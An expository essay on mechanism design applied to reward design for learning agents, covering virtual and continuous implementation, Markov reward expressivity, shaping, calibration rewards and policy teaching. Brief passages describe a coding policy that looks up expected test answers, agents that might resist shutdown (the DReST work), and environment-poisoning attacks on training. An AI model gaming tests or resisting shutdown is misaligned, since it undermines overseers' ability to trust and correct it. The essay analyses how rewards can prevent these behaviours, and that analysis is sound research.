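Mistakes are also expensive, because if the seller challenges an honest report of low quality, the two parties lose 18 between them and the item may stay with the seller. Gavan and Penta show that when agents might have a wide enough range of preferences, no mechanism can satisfy certain plausible limits on what may happen after a deviation, whatever the equilibrium concept, so adding stages would not help.

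The mechanism requires the agents to look ahead, to share almost perfect knowledge of the state, and to trust each other's rationality even after a move that a rational agent would not have made. A language model that reasons before it acts should manage three steps of foresight, but training by reward does not itself guarantee this. Suppose two networks learn to play the game when the quality is high, and settle into a pattern where the buyer reports low and the seller does not challenge. The test never occurs, so the buyer earns the same return whether or not it would accept the offer. The seller gains from challenging only if the buyer would accept more than about 71% of the time. In a small game, a developer can deal with this by starting some training episodes at the test. This is harder in a large game, where she would have to cover every situation that a threat might involve.

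### Getting the right outcome almost always

Virtual implementation requires the mechanism to give the desired outcome with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, but not exactly 1. In most settings, this removes the obstacle of monotonicity. Take the altered energy example, where only Alice's ranking of coal and nuclear power changes. Suppose that in state 1 the authority replaces the certainty of oil with a lottery that gives oil with probability 97% and each other fuel with probability 1%. Moving the 1% for coal to nuclear power makes the lottery worse for Alice in state 1 and better in state 2. The original lottery therefore falls below the modified one in her ranking between the two states, so the authority can use the modified lottery as a test allocation.

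Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, prove that with three or more agents, under very weak assumptions about preferences, a designer can virtually implement any single-valued rule. Their mechanisms are finite, need no integer games and allow for agents who randomise. The agents need only avoid strictly dominated strategies, which are worse than some other strategy whatever the other agents do, and expect one another to do the same. Once these strategies are discarded, more may become dominated in the smaller game that remains, so the agents discard those too and repeat the process until none are left to discard.

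Each agent makes an initial report and then reports the state again many times. A small lottery gives each agent a strict incentive to make that initial report honestly. Each later report controls only a small part of the decision, and the first agent to depart from the initial report pays a fine.

*Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction* (Katok, Sefton and Yavas, 2002) isolates the splitting and the fine in a two-player game. Each player chooses *a* or *b*. They get 100 each if both choose *a*, 200 each if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. The designer wants both to choose *a*, although the players would both prefer to choose *b* together. In the full mechanism, *a* corresponds to repeating the initial report and *b* to departing from it.

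The designer splits the game into ten parts, each worth a tenth of the original payoffs, and the players submit all ten choices at once. Whoever has the earliest *b* pays a fine of 50, and both pay if their first *b* comes in the same part. If both players plan to choose *b* in part 1, a player who switches to *a* in that part loses the 20 from matching but avoids the fine of 50. If his opponent starts with *a* instead, switching gains him 10 and can't increase his fine. Starting with *b* is therefore dominated. Once each player knows that the other will start with *a*, the same calculation rules out *b* in part 2. After ten rounds only a sequence of ten *a*'s is left, so nobody pays a fine.

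The fine has to outweigh only what a player can gain in a single part, so it must exceed 200 divided by the number of parts:

| Parts | Fine must exceed | Rounds of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 1,000 |

With 1,000 parts, a fine of 21 cents is in theory enough to stop two people from collecting an extra 100 dollars each. Jacob Glazer and Robert Rosenthal objected in 1992 that real players would abandon the reasoning and choose the outcome they both prefer. In *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal* (1992), Abreu and Matsushima answered that conventional decision theory accepts the reasoning, and that its known paradoxes don't apply when everyone moves at once. Sefton and Yavaş point out in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms* (1996) that the dispute was about how people would behave. Laboratory players usually carried out only three or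 four rounds of the reasoning.

If both players stop after four rounds, they may choose *a* in the first four parts and *b* in the rest. The designer then gets the outcome she wants in 40% of the decision if it has ten parts, but in only 4% if it has a hundred. Adding parts to reduce the fine can therefore make the outcome worse. A designer who can count on only three rounds should use three parts and a fine of at least 67.

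Some later mechanisms require less reasoning from the agents. Under extra conditions on the environment, the mechanism in *Virtual Implementation in Separable Bayesian Environments Using Simple Mechanisms* (Arya, Glover and Young, 1995) needs only two rounds of elimination, and its set of messages doesn't grow as the approximation improves. *Exact Implementation* (Abreu and Matsushima, 1994) uses arbitrarily small fines to remove the small chance of a wrong outcome, but the agents must also avoid weakly dominated strategies, as Jackson's agents do. In *Virtual Implementation in Backwards Induction* (Glazer and Motty Perry, 1994), the agents move in turn and reason by backward induction instead of rounds of elimination.

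Virtual implementation also requires the designer to carry out the wrong outcome when the lottery selects it. Aghion and colleagues note that everyone may know by then that this outcome is very inefficient, so the parties would have reason to renegotiate. They add that the approach is sensitive to small departures from expected utility, the assumption that agents value a lottery at the average value of its outcomes.

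Reinforcement learning fits this last assumption well, since the return is an average. A learner also may not need the chain of reasoning. Once the other agents have stopped choosing *b* in part 1, the reward makes *b* in part 2 unprofitable, and training can eliminate it without any agent reasoning about what the others know. But this takes many steps, and with a hundred parts and a fine of 3, each correction may be worth only 1 point.

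The argument also assumes that each agent responds to its own payoff, taking the other's behaviour as given. If a developer trains one network to play both roles and rewards it with the sum of their payoffs, the fine won't deter it from choosing *b*. With a hundred parts and a fine of 3, choosing *b* throughout earns each role 197, compared with 100 for choosing *a*.

### Partial implementation under slightly wrong beliefs

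A defender of partial implementation might consider both constructions unnecessary, because the other equilibria don't matter if the agents can be expected to play the good one. In *Continuous Implementation*, Oury and Tercieux (2012) also ask only for a mechanism with one good equilibrium, but they require that a good equilibrium still exist when the agents' beliefs differ slightly from those the designer assumed. They find that this requirement is closely tied to a demanding kind of full implementation.

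Full implementation in rationalizable strategies requires an acceptable outcome even when agents' rationalizable strategies don't form an equilibrium. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the others will do, where the others are also choosing best replies to some belief, and so on. In an equilibrium these beliefs must also be correct, so every equilibrium strategy is rationalizable, but agents who guess wrongly about one another can play rationalizable strategies that aren't an equilibrium.

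A mechanism that Moore and Repullo describe shows how slightly wrong beliefs cause trouble. Suppose Alice and Bob both know whether the state is 1 or 2, and each announces a state. If they agree, the designer carries out the outcome intended for that state. If they disagree, both get something they dislike. As in the planner's poll, it is an equilibrium for both to tell the truth and also for both to tell the same lie.

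Let the state be 1, and imagine an Alice who knows this but thinks Bob is sure it is 2. She expects him to announce 2, so she announces 2 as well to avoid a disagreement. Next, imagine a Bob who knows that the state is 1 and that Alice knows it, but who thinks she is this Alice. He expects her to announce 2 and does the same. Another Alice might think she faces this Bob, and so on. After a hundred steps, the agent's beliefs are correct through a hundred layers of "she knows that he knows", but the agent still announces 2. So if agents with exactly the assumed beliefs are honest in equilibrium, agents whose beliefs differ from these only slightly have to lie.

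The proof in Oury and Tercieux's supplement to the paper generalises this chain. It starts with any message that is rationalizable for an ordinary agent within the part of the mechanism that the good equilibrium can bring into play. Such a message is a best reply to some belief about the others' messages. Oury and Tercieux construct an agent who holds that belief because he thinks he faces agents who are sure to send those messages. They then repeat the step so that his beliefs match the ordinary agent's through more and more layers, and he sends the message every time. If outcomes must change only slightly when beliefs do, the message has to give the right outcome for the ordinary agent too. This holds for every such message, so the mechanism fully implements the rule in rationalizable strategies, perhaps after some messages are removed. The converse holds for finite mechanisms. Oury and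 Tercieux's 2009 working paper shows that the rule must also be Maskin monotonic when the agents have complete information.

The proof needs a way to break ties, since a message may be only one of several best replies. Oury and Tercieux assume that sending a message can slightly reduce an agent's payoff, and that agents with nearby beliefs may think one particular message reduces it slightly less than the rest. Their definition of "nearby" is more contestable. They count two agents as close if their beliefs nearly agree through many layers, even if they differ completely at deeper ones.

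Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2022), in *Continuous implementation with direct revelation mechanisms*, show that the requirements depend on which layers of belief must stay close. If every layer must stay close at once, honesty roughly needs only to be a strict equilibrium, where each agent would lose by deviating alone. Alice and Bob's honest equilibrium meets this weaker condition. If only the lower layers must stay close, honest direct mechanisms need a unique rationalizable strategy for each agent. In one of their examples, the designer can restore continuity by adding a third message that nobody sends under the original beliefs, much as Whitmeyer's extra message removes a bad equilibrium.

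The staged mechanism is fragile in a more serious way, because it fails even under the doubts that Aghion and colleagues consider, which leave the true state almost common knowledge. A defender of partial implementation has a reasonable reply to Oury and Tercieux if honesty is strictly best and the designer can make the facts public, so that everyone sees everyone else learn them, but this reply doesn't work for the buyer and the seller.

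de Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2021), in *Continuous Level-k Mechanism Design*, question the assumption that agents reason without limit. In their model, a level-0 agent tells the truth, a level-1 agent replies to level 0, and so on up to some maximum. They find that robustness to small errors in beliefs then comes almost for free. In the chain above, an agent who can reason through only three levels will announce the true state if his beliefs are correct through at least four layers, because he never gets as far as the error. But agents who reason this little would also defeat an Abreu–Matsushima mechanism with many parts. The same shallow reasoning helps a designer who relies on one good equilibrium and hurts one who relies on long chains of elimination.

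Two AI agents may hold mistaken beliefs about each other because they have read different documents or remember different conversations. Whether such an error spreads depends on how far each agent reasons about the other. A developer can limit such errors by giving both agents the same information and telling each that the other has it, but the agents may still interpret it differently.

A single learner has no other players to form beliefs about, so its rationalizable strategies are its optimal ones, and only the tie-breaking step of the argument remains. If working out an honest probability lowers the net payoff of a forecaster on constant pay by even 0.0001 more than reporting one half does, honesty is no longer optimal. Similarly, if a reward ties an acceptable policy with an unacceptable one, any small penalty in training that the developer left out of her calculation can make the acceptable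 policy suboptimal.

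## Can a reward function make only acceptable policies optimal?

In a Markov decision process with finitely many states, a single learner always sees which state it is in. In each state it picks an action, which earns a reward and leads to another state, possibly at random. The usual reward in this setting, called a Markov reward, depends on the current state and action, and sometimes on the next state, but not on anything earlier.

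Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask which behaviours a designer can single out with such a reward. Their designer starts from a set of acceptable policies. All the policies they consider are deterministic, meaning that the learner always takes the same action in a given state. They define two ways for a reward to match the set:

- Equal criterion: all acceptable policies earn the same return, and every other policy earns less.
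- Range criterion: every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one, but the acceptable policies may earn different amounts.

The equal criterion is exact full implementation for one agent, because the optimal policies are precisely the acceptable ones. The range criterion implies full implementation in the looser sense, since the best policy must be acceptable. Unlike full implementation, it also requires that even the worst acceptable policy has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

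### Two states and two actions

A simplified version of an example from Abel and colleagues shows how the criteria differ. The learner passes through two states, once each, and in each state chooses action 1 or action 2. The four policies are 11, 12, 21 and 22, where 12 means taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. Suppose every policy except 22 is acceptable.

The equal criterion is impossible to meet here. Policies 11 and 12 tie only if both actions give the same reward in the second state, and 11 and 21 tie only if both give the same reward in the first. But if both conditions hold, 22 ties with them too. A reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 in each state meets the range criterion. Policy 11 then gets a total reward of 2, policies 12 and 21 get 1, and policy 22 gets 0.

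Now suppose that only 12 and 21 are acceptable, so the learner has to use each action once. Policies 12 and 21 earn the same total as 11 and 22 whatever the rewards, because each pair takes each action once in each state. The two acceptable policies therefore can't each earn more than both unacceptable ones, and no Markov reward meets either criterion. Abel and colleagues use this case to prove that no Markov reward can express some sets of acceptable policies. They also give the example of an instruction to keep moving in one direction across a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

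Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe exactly which sets of policies can be the optimal set for some Markov reward. The designer must be able to build the set state by state. She lists one or more permitted actions for each state, and the set has to contain every policy that uses only permitted actions. Any set of this form is possible, since she can pay 0 for permitted actions and −1 for the rest. No other set is possible, because an action that is optimal in one state remains optimal whichever optimal actions the learner takes elsewhere. (Optimal here means optimal from every state, including states that the policy would not visit.)

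With two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies and 15 non-empty sets that a designer might consider acceptable. A suitable Markov reward exists for this many of them:

| What the designer requires | Sets for which a reward exists |
|---|---|
| The acceptable policies are exactly the optimal ones (equal) | 9 of 15 |
| Every acceptable policy beats every unacceptable one (range) | 13 of 15 |
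| Every optimal policy is acceptable (looser full implementation) | 15 of 15 |

The first row follows from Skalse and Abate's result, since there are three ways to choose the permitted actions in each state. The range criterion fails only for the pairs {12, 21} and {11, 22}.

The same result means that a randomised policy can be optimal under a Markov reward, but it can't be the only optimal policy. If a learner earns the highest return by playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, then each of the three actions must be optimal, so the learner would earn just as much by always playing rock.

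### Computing a reward

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. It uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state. Each weight is the average number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later times discounted. Once the designer has calculated these weights, the requirement that policy A earn more than policy B becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming can solve many such inequalities at once.

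The acceptable policies need to be compared only with their unacceptable neighbours, which differ from some acceptable policy in a single state. Comparing them with every other policy would take too long, since three actions in 20 states already give about 3.5 billion policies. Checking the neighbours is enough because a learner can turn any policy into an optimal one through a series of improvements that each change the action in one state. If every acceptable policy is better than all the neighbours, a series that starts inside the acceptable set can't leave it, so the optimum must be inside. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy must then enter the set through a neighbour. That neighbour is at least as good as the starting policy but worse than every acceptable one, so the starting policy is also worse than every acceptable one.

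The program chooses rewards to maximise the smallest gap between acceptable policies and their neighbours. If it can't make this gap positive, no suitable reward exists. The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the number of acceptable policies, which may be enormous. This result also requires that rewards can be any number. A closely related problem, in which rewards must be 0 or 1, is NP-hard.

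Abel and colleagues estimated how often suitable rewards exist by generating small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and testing 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each setting. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward. Suitable rewards existed more often under the range criterion than under the equal one, and less often as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results don't show how often a real designer would find that no suitable reward exists, because she is unlikely to choose acceptable policies at random.

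Abel and colleagues also tested a computed reward on a grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways on each move. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, they aimed in a safe direction and relied on slipping to make progress. Across 50 runs, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, quickly found one of these policies with the computed reward. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. Abel and colleagues expected the computed reward to speed up learning because the acceptable policies contain so much knowledge.

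### What the designer has to know

Most designers don't need every acceptable policy to be optimal. They can choose one acceptable policy and assign a reward of 0 to the action it takes in each state and −1 to every other action. The chosen policy receives 0. A policy that departs from it in any state the learner reaches receives less than 0, so every optimal policy produces the same behaviour as the chosen one. Full implementation in the looser sense is therefore possible in this setting whenever at least one acceptable policy exists.

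This makes the problem look easier than it is, because the designer has to know an acceptable action for every state the learner will reach. In Maskin's terms, she is like an energy authority that already knows which fuel is right and doesn't need to ask consumers. She could program the behaviour directly or train the learner to imitate it. Reinforcement learning is most useful when a designer can recognise a good result but doesn't know how to reach it. A chess programmer can give a reward of 1 for a win without knowing the winning moves, but she then accepts whichever policy wins most often, even one she hasn't thought of.

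The designer also has to know the environment. Abel and colleagues show that a set of acceptable policies may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. For example, if pulling a lever opens a gate in one building and locks it in another, a reward for pulling the lever will be wrong in one of them. Rewarding an open gate instead would solve this particular problem.

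Skalse and Abate describe instructions for which rewarding results doesn't help, such as "always remain able to return to the starting point". Whether the learner obeys depends on what it could do next, which varies with the environment even if its movements are the same. A designer who knows the environment can list the states from which return is possible and write a Markov reward that penalises the others. But no single Markov reward expresses the instruction in every environment, and Skalse and Abate think that requiring such detailed knowledge in advance goes against the purpose of reinforcement learning.

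They also think that asking only which policies are optimal is too weak a standard, because a learner in a complex environment will rarely find an optimal policy. They would prefer a reward that ranks all policies correctly, which is much harder to write.

### Bonuses that leave bad optima in place

Designers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. A careless bonus can make a bad policy optimal. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) cite a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learner on a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The learner rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the bonus whenever it headed towards the goal.

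Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which works like a height on a map. For a move from s to s′, she adds the bonus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the number by which each step of delay multiplies a reward. Without discounting, a learner that rides in a circle gains nothing, since it ends at the height where it started. With discounting, the bonuses along any endless path from s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on add up to

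[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

because each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total depends only on the starting state. The bonuses therefore change the return of every policy from that state by the same amount, and the optimal policies stay the same. Ng and colleagues also show that no other form of bonus guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the environment.

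Engineers value potential-based shaping because it doesn't change which policies are optimal, but this also means it can't rule out an unacceptable policy that is already optimal. The coding policy that looks up the expected test answers ties with the general solution before shaping, so they still tie afterwards, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

Potential-based bonuses are not the only changes that leave the optimal policies alone. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, identify all of them for a known environment. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one exactly when the designer can assign a number Ψ(s) to every state such that

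E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action a, with equality only for the actions that were optimal before. S′ is the state that follows, and Ψ(s) is the best return available from s under the new reward. To remove a bad optimum, the designer has to break one of these equalities, so that an action that used to be optimal now earns strictly less than the best alternative.

Shaping may still affect which of several tied policies the learner finds. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with different estimates of each action's value. A designer could therefore use potentials to start the learner closer to the good policy, although the bad one would remain optimal.

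### A bonus for honest confidence

A scoring rule can remove bad optima that an ordinary reward for correct answers leaves in place. Developers commonly train language models on questions with known answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model also states its confidence, the reward doesn't depend on it, just as the forecaster's constant payment doesn't depend on the forecast.

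Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward. The penalty is the squared error from the Brier score, treating the model's stated confidence q as a forecast that its answer is correct. For an answer with probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, this is highest only when q = p, so the model should report its confidence honestly. It then earns p², which grows with p, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. Every optimal response therefore gives a most likely answer and reports confidence in it honestly. If the designer accepts exactly these responses, the reward fully implements her aim.

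The two terms could conflict, because a model can avoid the penalty entirely by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. With the Brier penalty, this gives a reward of 0, which is less than the expected reward of p² for an honest answer with any chance p of being correct. With a logarithmic penalty, which is also strictly proper, the deliberately wrong answer can score higher. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, compared with 0 for the deliberate error. The logarithmic penalty fails because it has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues show that any bounded proper scoring rule works if the reward for correctness is large enough in comparison. Even with the Brier penalty, the incentive to try is small on hard questions, since an honest attempt with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward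 only 0.01 higher than a deliberate error.

They tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, using 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed the relevant paragraphs from some questions to give the model reason to be unsure. The table compares two versions of the trained model. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence.

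| | Correctness only | Correctness and Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, same kind of question | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

A model that was right 63% of the time and always assigned 100% confidence to its answers would have a calibration error of 0.37, so the model trained for correctness alone apparently assigned nearly 100% confidence almost every time. In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, the new reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

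These results match the theory well on the kind of question the model trained on. The model's calibration was much worse on the other datasets, though still better than its 0.40 before training. The proof doesn't cover those questions, since the model earned no reward for them. It also leaves the rest of the model's output unconstrained, such as the reasoning it writes before answering.

### Memory, thresholds and randomisation

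Some of the impossibility results no longer hold if the designer can use more than a single Markov reward. For example, a writer may use British or American spelling in a two-part report but must be consistent. If the designer scores each part without looking at the other, this is the same problem as accepting only 11 and 22, which no Markov reward can solve. If the second state includes which spelling the writer used in the first part, the designer can reward a match. For a language model, the state usually includes all the text so far, so this obstacle rarely arises within one document.

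Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show that a reward with memory can perfectly represent a designer's preferences over complete histories if those preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility. At each step, she rewards the learner by the amount that step changes the utility of the history so far. In general, this reward depends on everything that has happened. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom. Putting the same step before two possible continuations must not change which one she prefers, and may only weaken that preference by a discount factor that depends on the step.

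Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, keeps the rewards Markov but uses several of them, each with its own threshold. A policy is accepted if its return on every reward reaches that reward's threshold. To accept only 12 and 21, Miura gives action 2 a value of 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second. The first threshold rules out policies that use action 2 too little, and the second rules out those that use it too much. Miura proves that such rewards and thresholds can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, as long as no acceptable policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as an unacceptable one does.

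This guarantee fails for learners that randomise. Like 12 and 21, a learner that flips a fair coin in each state uses action 2 once on average, so it passes both thresholds. But half the time it takes the same action in both states. By Miura's conditions, no choice of rewards and thresholds that accepts 12 and 21 can exclude this policy, because its average behaviour is an even mixture of the two. The learner also has to satisfy constraints instead of maximising a single return, which is a different learning problem.

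Memory alone doesn't make randomisation uniquely optimal either. Under expected utility, a random mixture of histories can't be better than the best of them. But a designer can require randomisation by making the reward depend on earlier choices that the learner can't see. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how this idea applies to agents that might resist shutdown. Cullen and colleagues, building on earlier work by Thornley, want agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. When such an agent can influence how long it runs, it should choose between the available lengths at random and have no reason to prevent a shutdown. Their reward is called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories.

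A stripped-down example with two episodes shows how a discount for repetition can work. In each episode, the agent chooses a short run or a long one. The first episode pays 1. The second pays 1 if the agent chooses a different length from before, and a smaller amount λ if it chooses the same one. The agent has no record of the first episode, so it chooses the long run with the same probability p both times. Its expected total is

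1 + λ + 2(1 − λ)p(1 − p),

which is highest only at p = ½. If λ is 0.5, an agent that randomises evenly earns 1.75 on average, and one that always chooses the same length earns 1.5. An agent that could remember its first choice would do better still. It could always switch and earn 2, and its second choice would then be predictable. A developer who gives an agent notes or logs from earlier episodes may therefore undo the incentive to randomise.

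In gridworlds, which are small simulated mazes, Cullen and colleagues' agents came close to the best possible scores for both usefulness and choosing the length of a run at random. The researchers measure usefulness relative to the length of each run, so an agent that does all it can in a short run counts as fully useful. An agent can therefore get a perfect usefulness score and still accomplish less in total than one that always takes the longer run.

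## What if the learner stops short of the optimum?

Full implementation may not be enough, because training often ends slightly below the highest return. Suppose an acceptable policy earns a return of 10.00, the best unacceptable policy earns 9.98, and training can leave the learner up to 0.05 short of the highest return. The acceptable policy is the only optimal one, but the learner may adopt any policy that earns at least 9.95, including the unacceptable one. If ε is the largest shortfall the designer expects, she needs every policy within ε of the highest return to be acceptable.

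The margin is the return of the worst acceptable policy the learner might adopt minus the return of the best unacceptable one. A margin greater than ε is enough to keep the learner's policy acceptable. In the example the margin is 0.02, and the designer could raise it above ε by lowering the unacceptable policy's return below 9.95.

She might instead multiply all rewards by 10, which raises the returns to 100.0 and 99.8 and the margin between them to 0.2. This works if the shortfall has a fixed size, for example because a grader adds the same amount of noise to every score. It fails if the learner stops once it is within 0.5% of the highest return, because the shortfall then grows from 0.05 to 0.5. Some training algorithms also rescale rewards to a standard spread, which undoes the multiplication.

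A penalty for the unacceptable behaviour itself helps in both cases, but it may have to be very large if the learner can rarely misbehave. If a situation arises in one episode in 10,000, a penalty of 1 for acting badly in it lowers the expected return by only 0.0001. To get a margin of 0.05 from this penalty alone, the designer would have to set it at 500.

Randomisation causes a further problem. Suppose the good policy earns 10.00 and a bad one earns 9.00. A learner that follows the bad policy in 1% of episodes and the good policy in the rest earns 9.99 on average, and rarer misbehaviour brings the average even closer to 10.00. If the designer rejects every such mixture, no margin separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones. But the gap of 1.00 still limits how often the learner misbehaves, since a learner within 0.05 of the optimum can follow the bad policy in at most 5%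 of episodes. Much of the theory avoids the issue by considering only deterministic policies.

### Teaching one policy

In policy teaching, a designer tries to change an agent's behaviour by adding payments to the rewards it already receives. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, consider a designer who wants the agent to follow one target policy. She can attach payments to states but can't impose fines, and she has a limited budget. If she knows the agent's own rewards, she can use a linear program to find the cheapest suitable payments. The program requires the target action in each state to be better than every alternative by at least a small ε, so that the agent can't break a tie in favour of another policy.

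Some policies can't pass this test if the designer can reward only states. Suppose an environment has two states, the agent can stay or move, and the designer wants it to stay wherever it is. The agent strictly prefers to stay in a state only if that state is worth more than the other, which can't be true of both. Rewarding the action "stay" solves the problem.

The task becomes harder when the designer has no particular policy in mind and wants the most valuable behaviour she can induce within her budget. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008), Zhang and Parkes prove that this problem is NP-hard. They imagine an agent that passes a row of items and decides whether to carry each one. The agent loses reward equal to the weight of each item it carries, and the designer has to make up that loss from her budget. Choosing which items the agent should carry is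 then the knapsack problem, a standard hard problem about packing the most value under a weight limit.

*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to an attacker who tampers with someone else's training environment. The attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards, the transitions between states, or both that lets his target policy beat every other deterministic policy by at least ε. This margin applies to the score of the whole policy. Besides breaking ties, it helps limit how often a learner that is still exploring departs from the target. For some algorithms, researchers have bounded how many actions the learner takes that no near-optimal policy would take, and if the target is the only near-optimal policy, every departure from it counts as such an action.

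### Admissible policy teaching

Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, replace the single target with a set of admissible policies. The designer lists the actions she permits in each state, and a policy is admissible if it takes only permitted actions in the states it visits. She starts from an original reward R₀ that describes the task and wants to change it as little as possible. Let A be the set of admissible policies and J₀(π) the score of policy π under R₀, which is its discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ. For a new reward R, let O_ε(R) contain every deterministic policy whose score under R is less than ε below the best. She chooses R to minimise

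max over π in O_ε(R) of [‖R − R₀‖ − λJ₀(π)], subject to O_ε(R) ⊆ A.

‖R − R₀‖ is the square root of the sum of squared changes to the reward, and λ is the weight the designer gives to performance on the original task. The constraint is full implementation with a margin, since it requires every near-optimal deterministic policy to be admissible. Because of the maximum, the designer plans for the near-optimal policy that performs worst on the original task.

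Without the cost term, the designer could just impose large penalties for departing from one admissible policy, but finding a low-cost change to the reward is much harder. Banihashem and colleagues prove that even when λ = 0, so that only the cost matters, approximating the minimum is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within a certain factor of the minimum, and this factor grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of state–action pairs. The difficulty is choosing among the admissible policies, which can be exponentially many. Once the designer has chosen one, an efficient algorithm can approximate the lowest-cost reward that makes the learner follow it.

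The problem is easy when actions don't affect which state comes next, because the designer can then treat each state separately. Suppose that in some state a forbidden action has a reward of 10 and the best permitted action has a reward of 6, and the designer needs the permitted action's reward to be higher by at least 1. The smallest change that achieves this lowers the forbidden action's reward to 7.5 and raises the permitted action's to 8.5. The gap needed in each state is ε divided by how often the learner visits that state, so rarely visited states need larger gaps.

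For the general case, Banihashem and colleagues study a simpler problem, in which the designer chooses one admissible policy and makes it beat by ε every policy that acts differently in the states it visits. The solution satisfies the original constraint, and its objective exceeds the true minimum by at most ε√(|S||A|)/μ. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and μ is the lowest nonzero frequency with which any deterministic policy visits a state. In a large environment μ can be tiny, which makes the guarantee weak.

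The simpler problem is still NP-hard, so they use a local search. It starts with the admissible policy that performs best on the original task. It then forbids one of that policy's actions, finds the best policy that remains, and keeps the change if this improves the objective. It starts with the actions that give up the most value under the original reward, since these tend to require larger changes to the reward to enforce. The search stops when no single change helps, and its result is never worse than its starting point.

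They tested the search in three small navigation environments with ε = 0.1 and λ = 1. In the first, the agent must keep away from the edge of a cliff. In the second, it must not take actions that lead to the most rewarding goal, because someone might hack them. In the third, it is rewarded for walking on grass that the designer wants to protect. The table gives the objective when the designer enforces each method's chosen policy; lower values are better. For each admissible policy, the greedy method finds the single action that loses the most under the original reward, then picks the policy for which this loss is smallest.

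| | Best admissible policy | Greedy method | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Hacked actions | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the cliff environment, the greedy method chose a policy that moves back and forth between the starting cell and the one below it. This policy is admissible because the agent never goes near the edge, but the agent also never reaches the goal. A list of forbidden actions can therefore poorly describe what the designer wants, even if her reward enforces the list with a comfortable margin. The methods also need a table of every state and a known model of the environment, which a developer training a large network doesn't have.

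### Optimistic and pessimistic designers

A designer who sets a reward before the learner responds is the leader in a Stackelberg game, and the learner is the follower. If several responses are equally good for the learner, an optimistic designer assumes it will choose the one the designer likes best, and a pessimistic designer assumes it will choose the one the designer likes least. Game theorists call the resulting solutions strong and weak Stackelberg equilibria. The optimistic assumption corresponds to partial implementation, and the pessimistic one to full implementation.

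Much of the work on principals and agents optimistically assumes that an indifferent agent will do what the principal wants, partly because this simplifies the math. Suppose a worker would take a job at any wage above 1, refuse it at any wage below 1, and be indifferent at exactly 1. An optimistic firm pays 1 and expects him to work. A pessimistic firm has to pay more than 1, but it has no best wage, because it could always pay slightly less and he would still work. The optimistic assumption is harmless here because a wage of 1.01 is enough to remove the tie.

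*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) gives another justification, that a single indifferent follower may as well do the leader a favour. The paper doesn't extend this to several followers, who may all prefer an equilibrium that is bad for the leader. The justification is also weak for reward design, because a learning algorithm has no goodwill towards the designer. In the paper's model, the leader prepares for the worst equilibrium and for small mistakes by the followers. Even as the permitted mistakes shrink to zero, her guaranteed payoff can stay below her payoff in the worst exact equilibrium.

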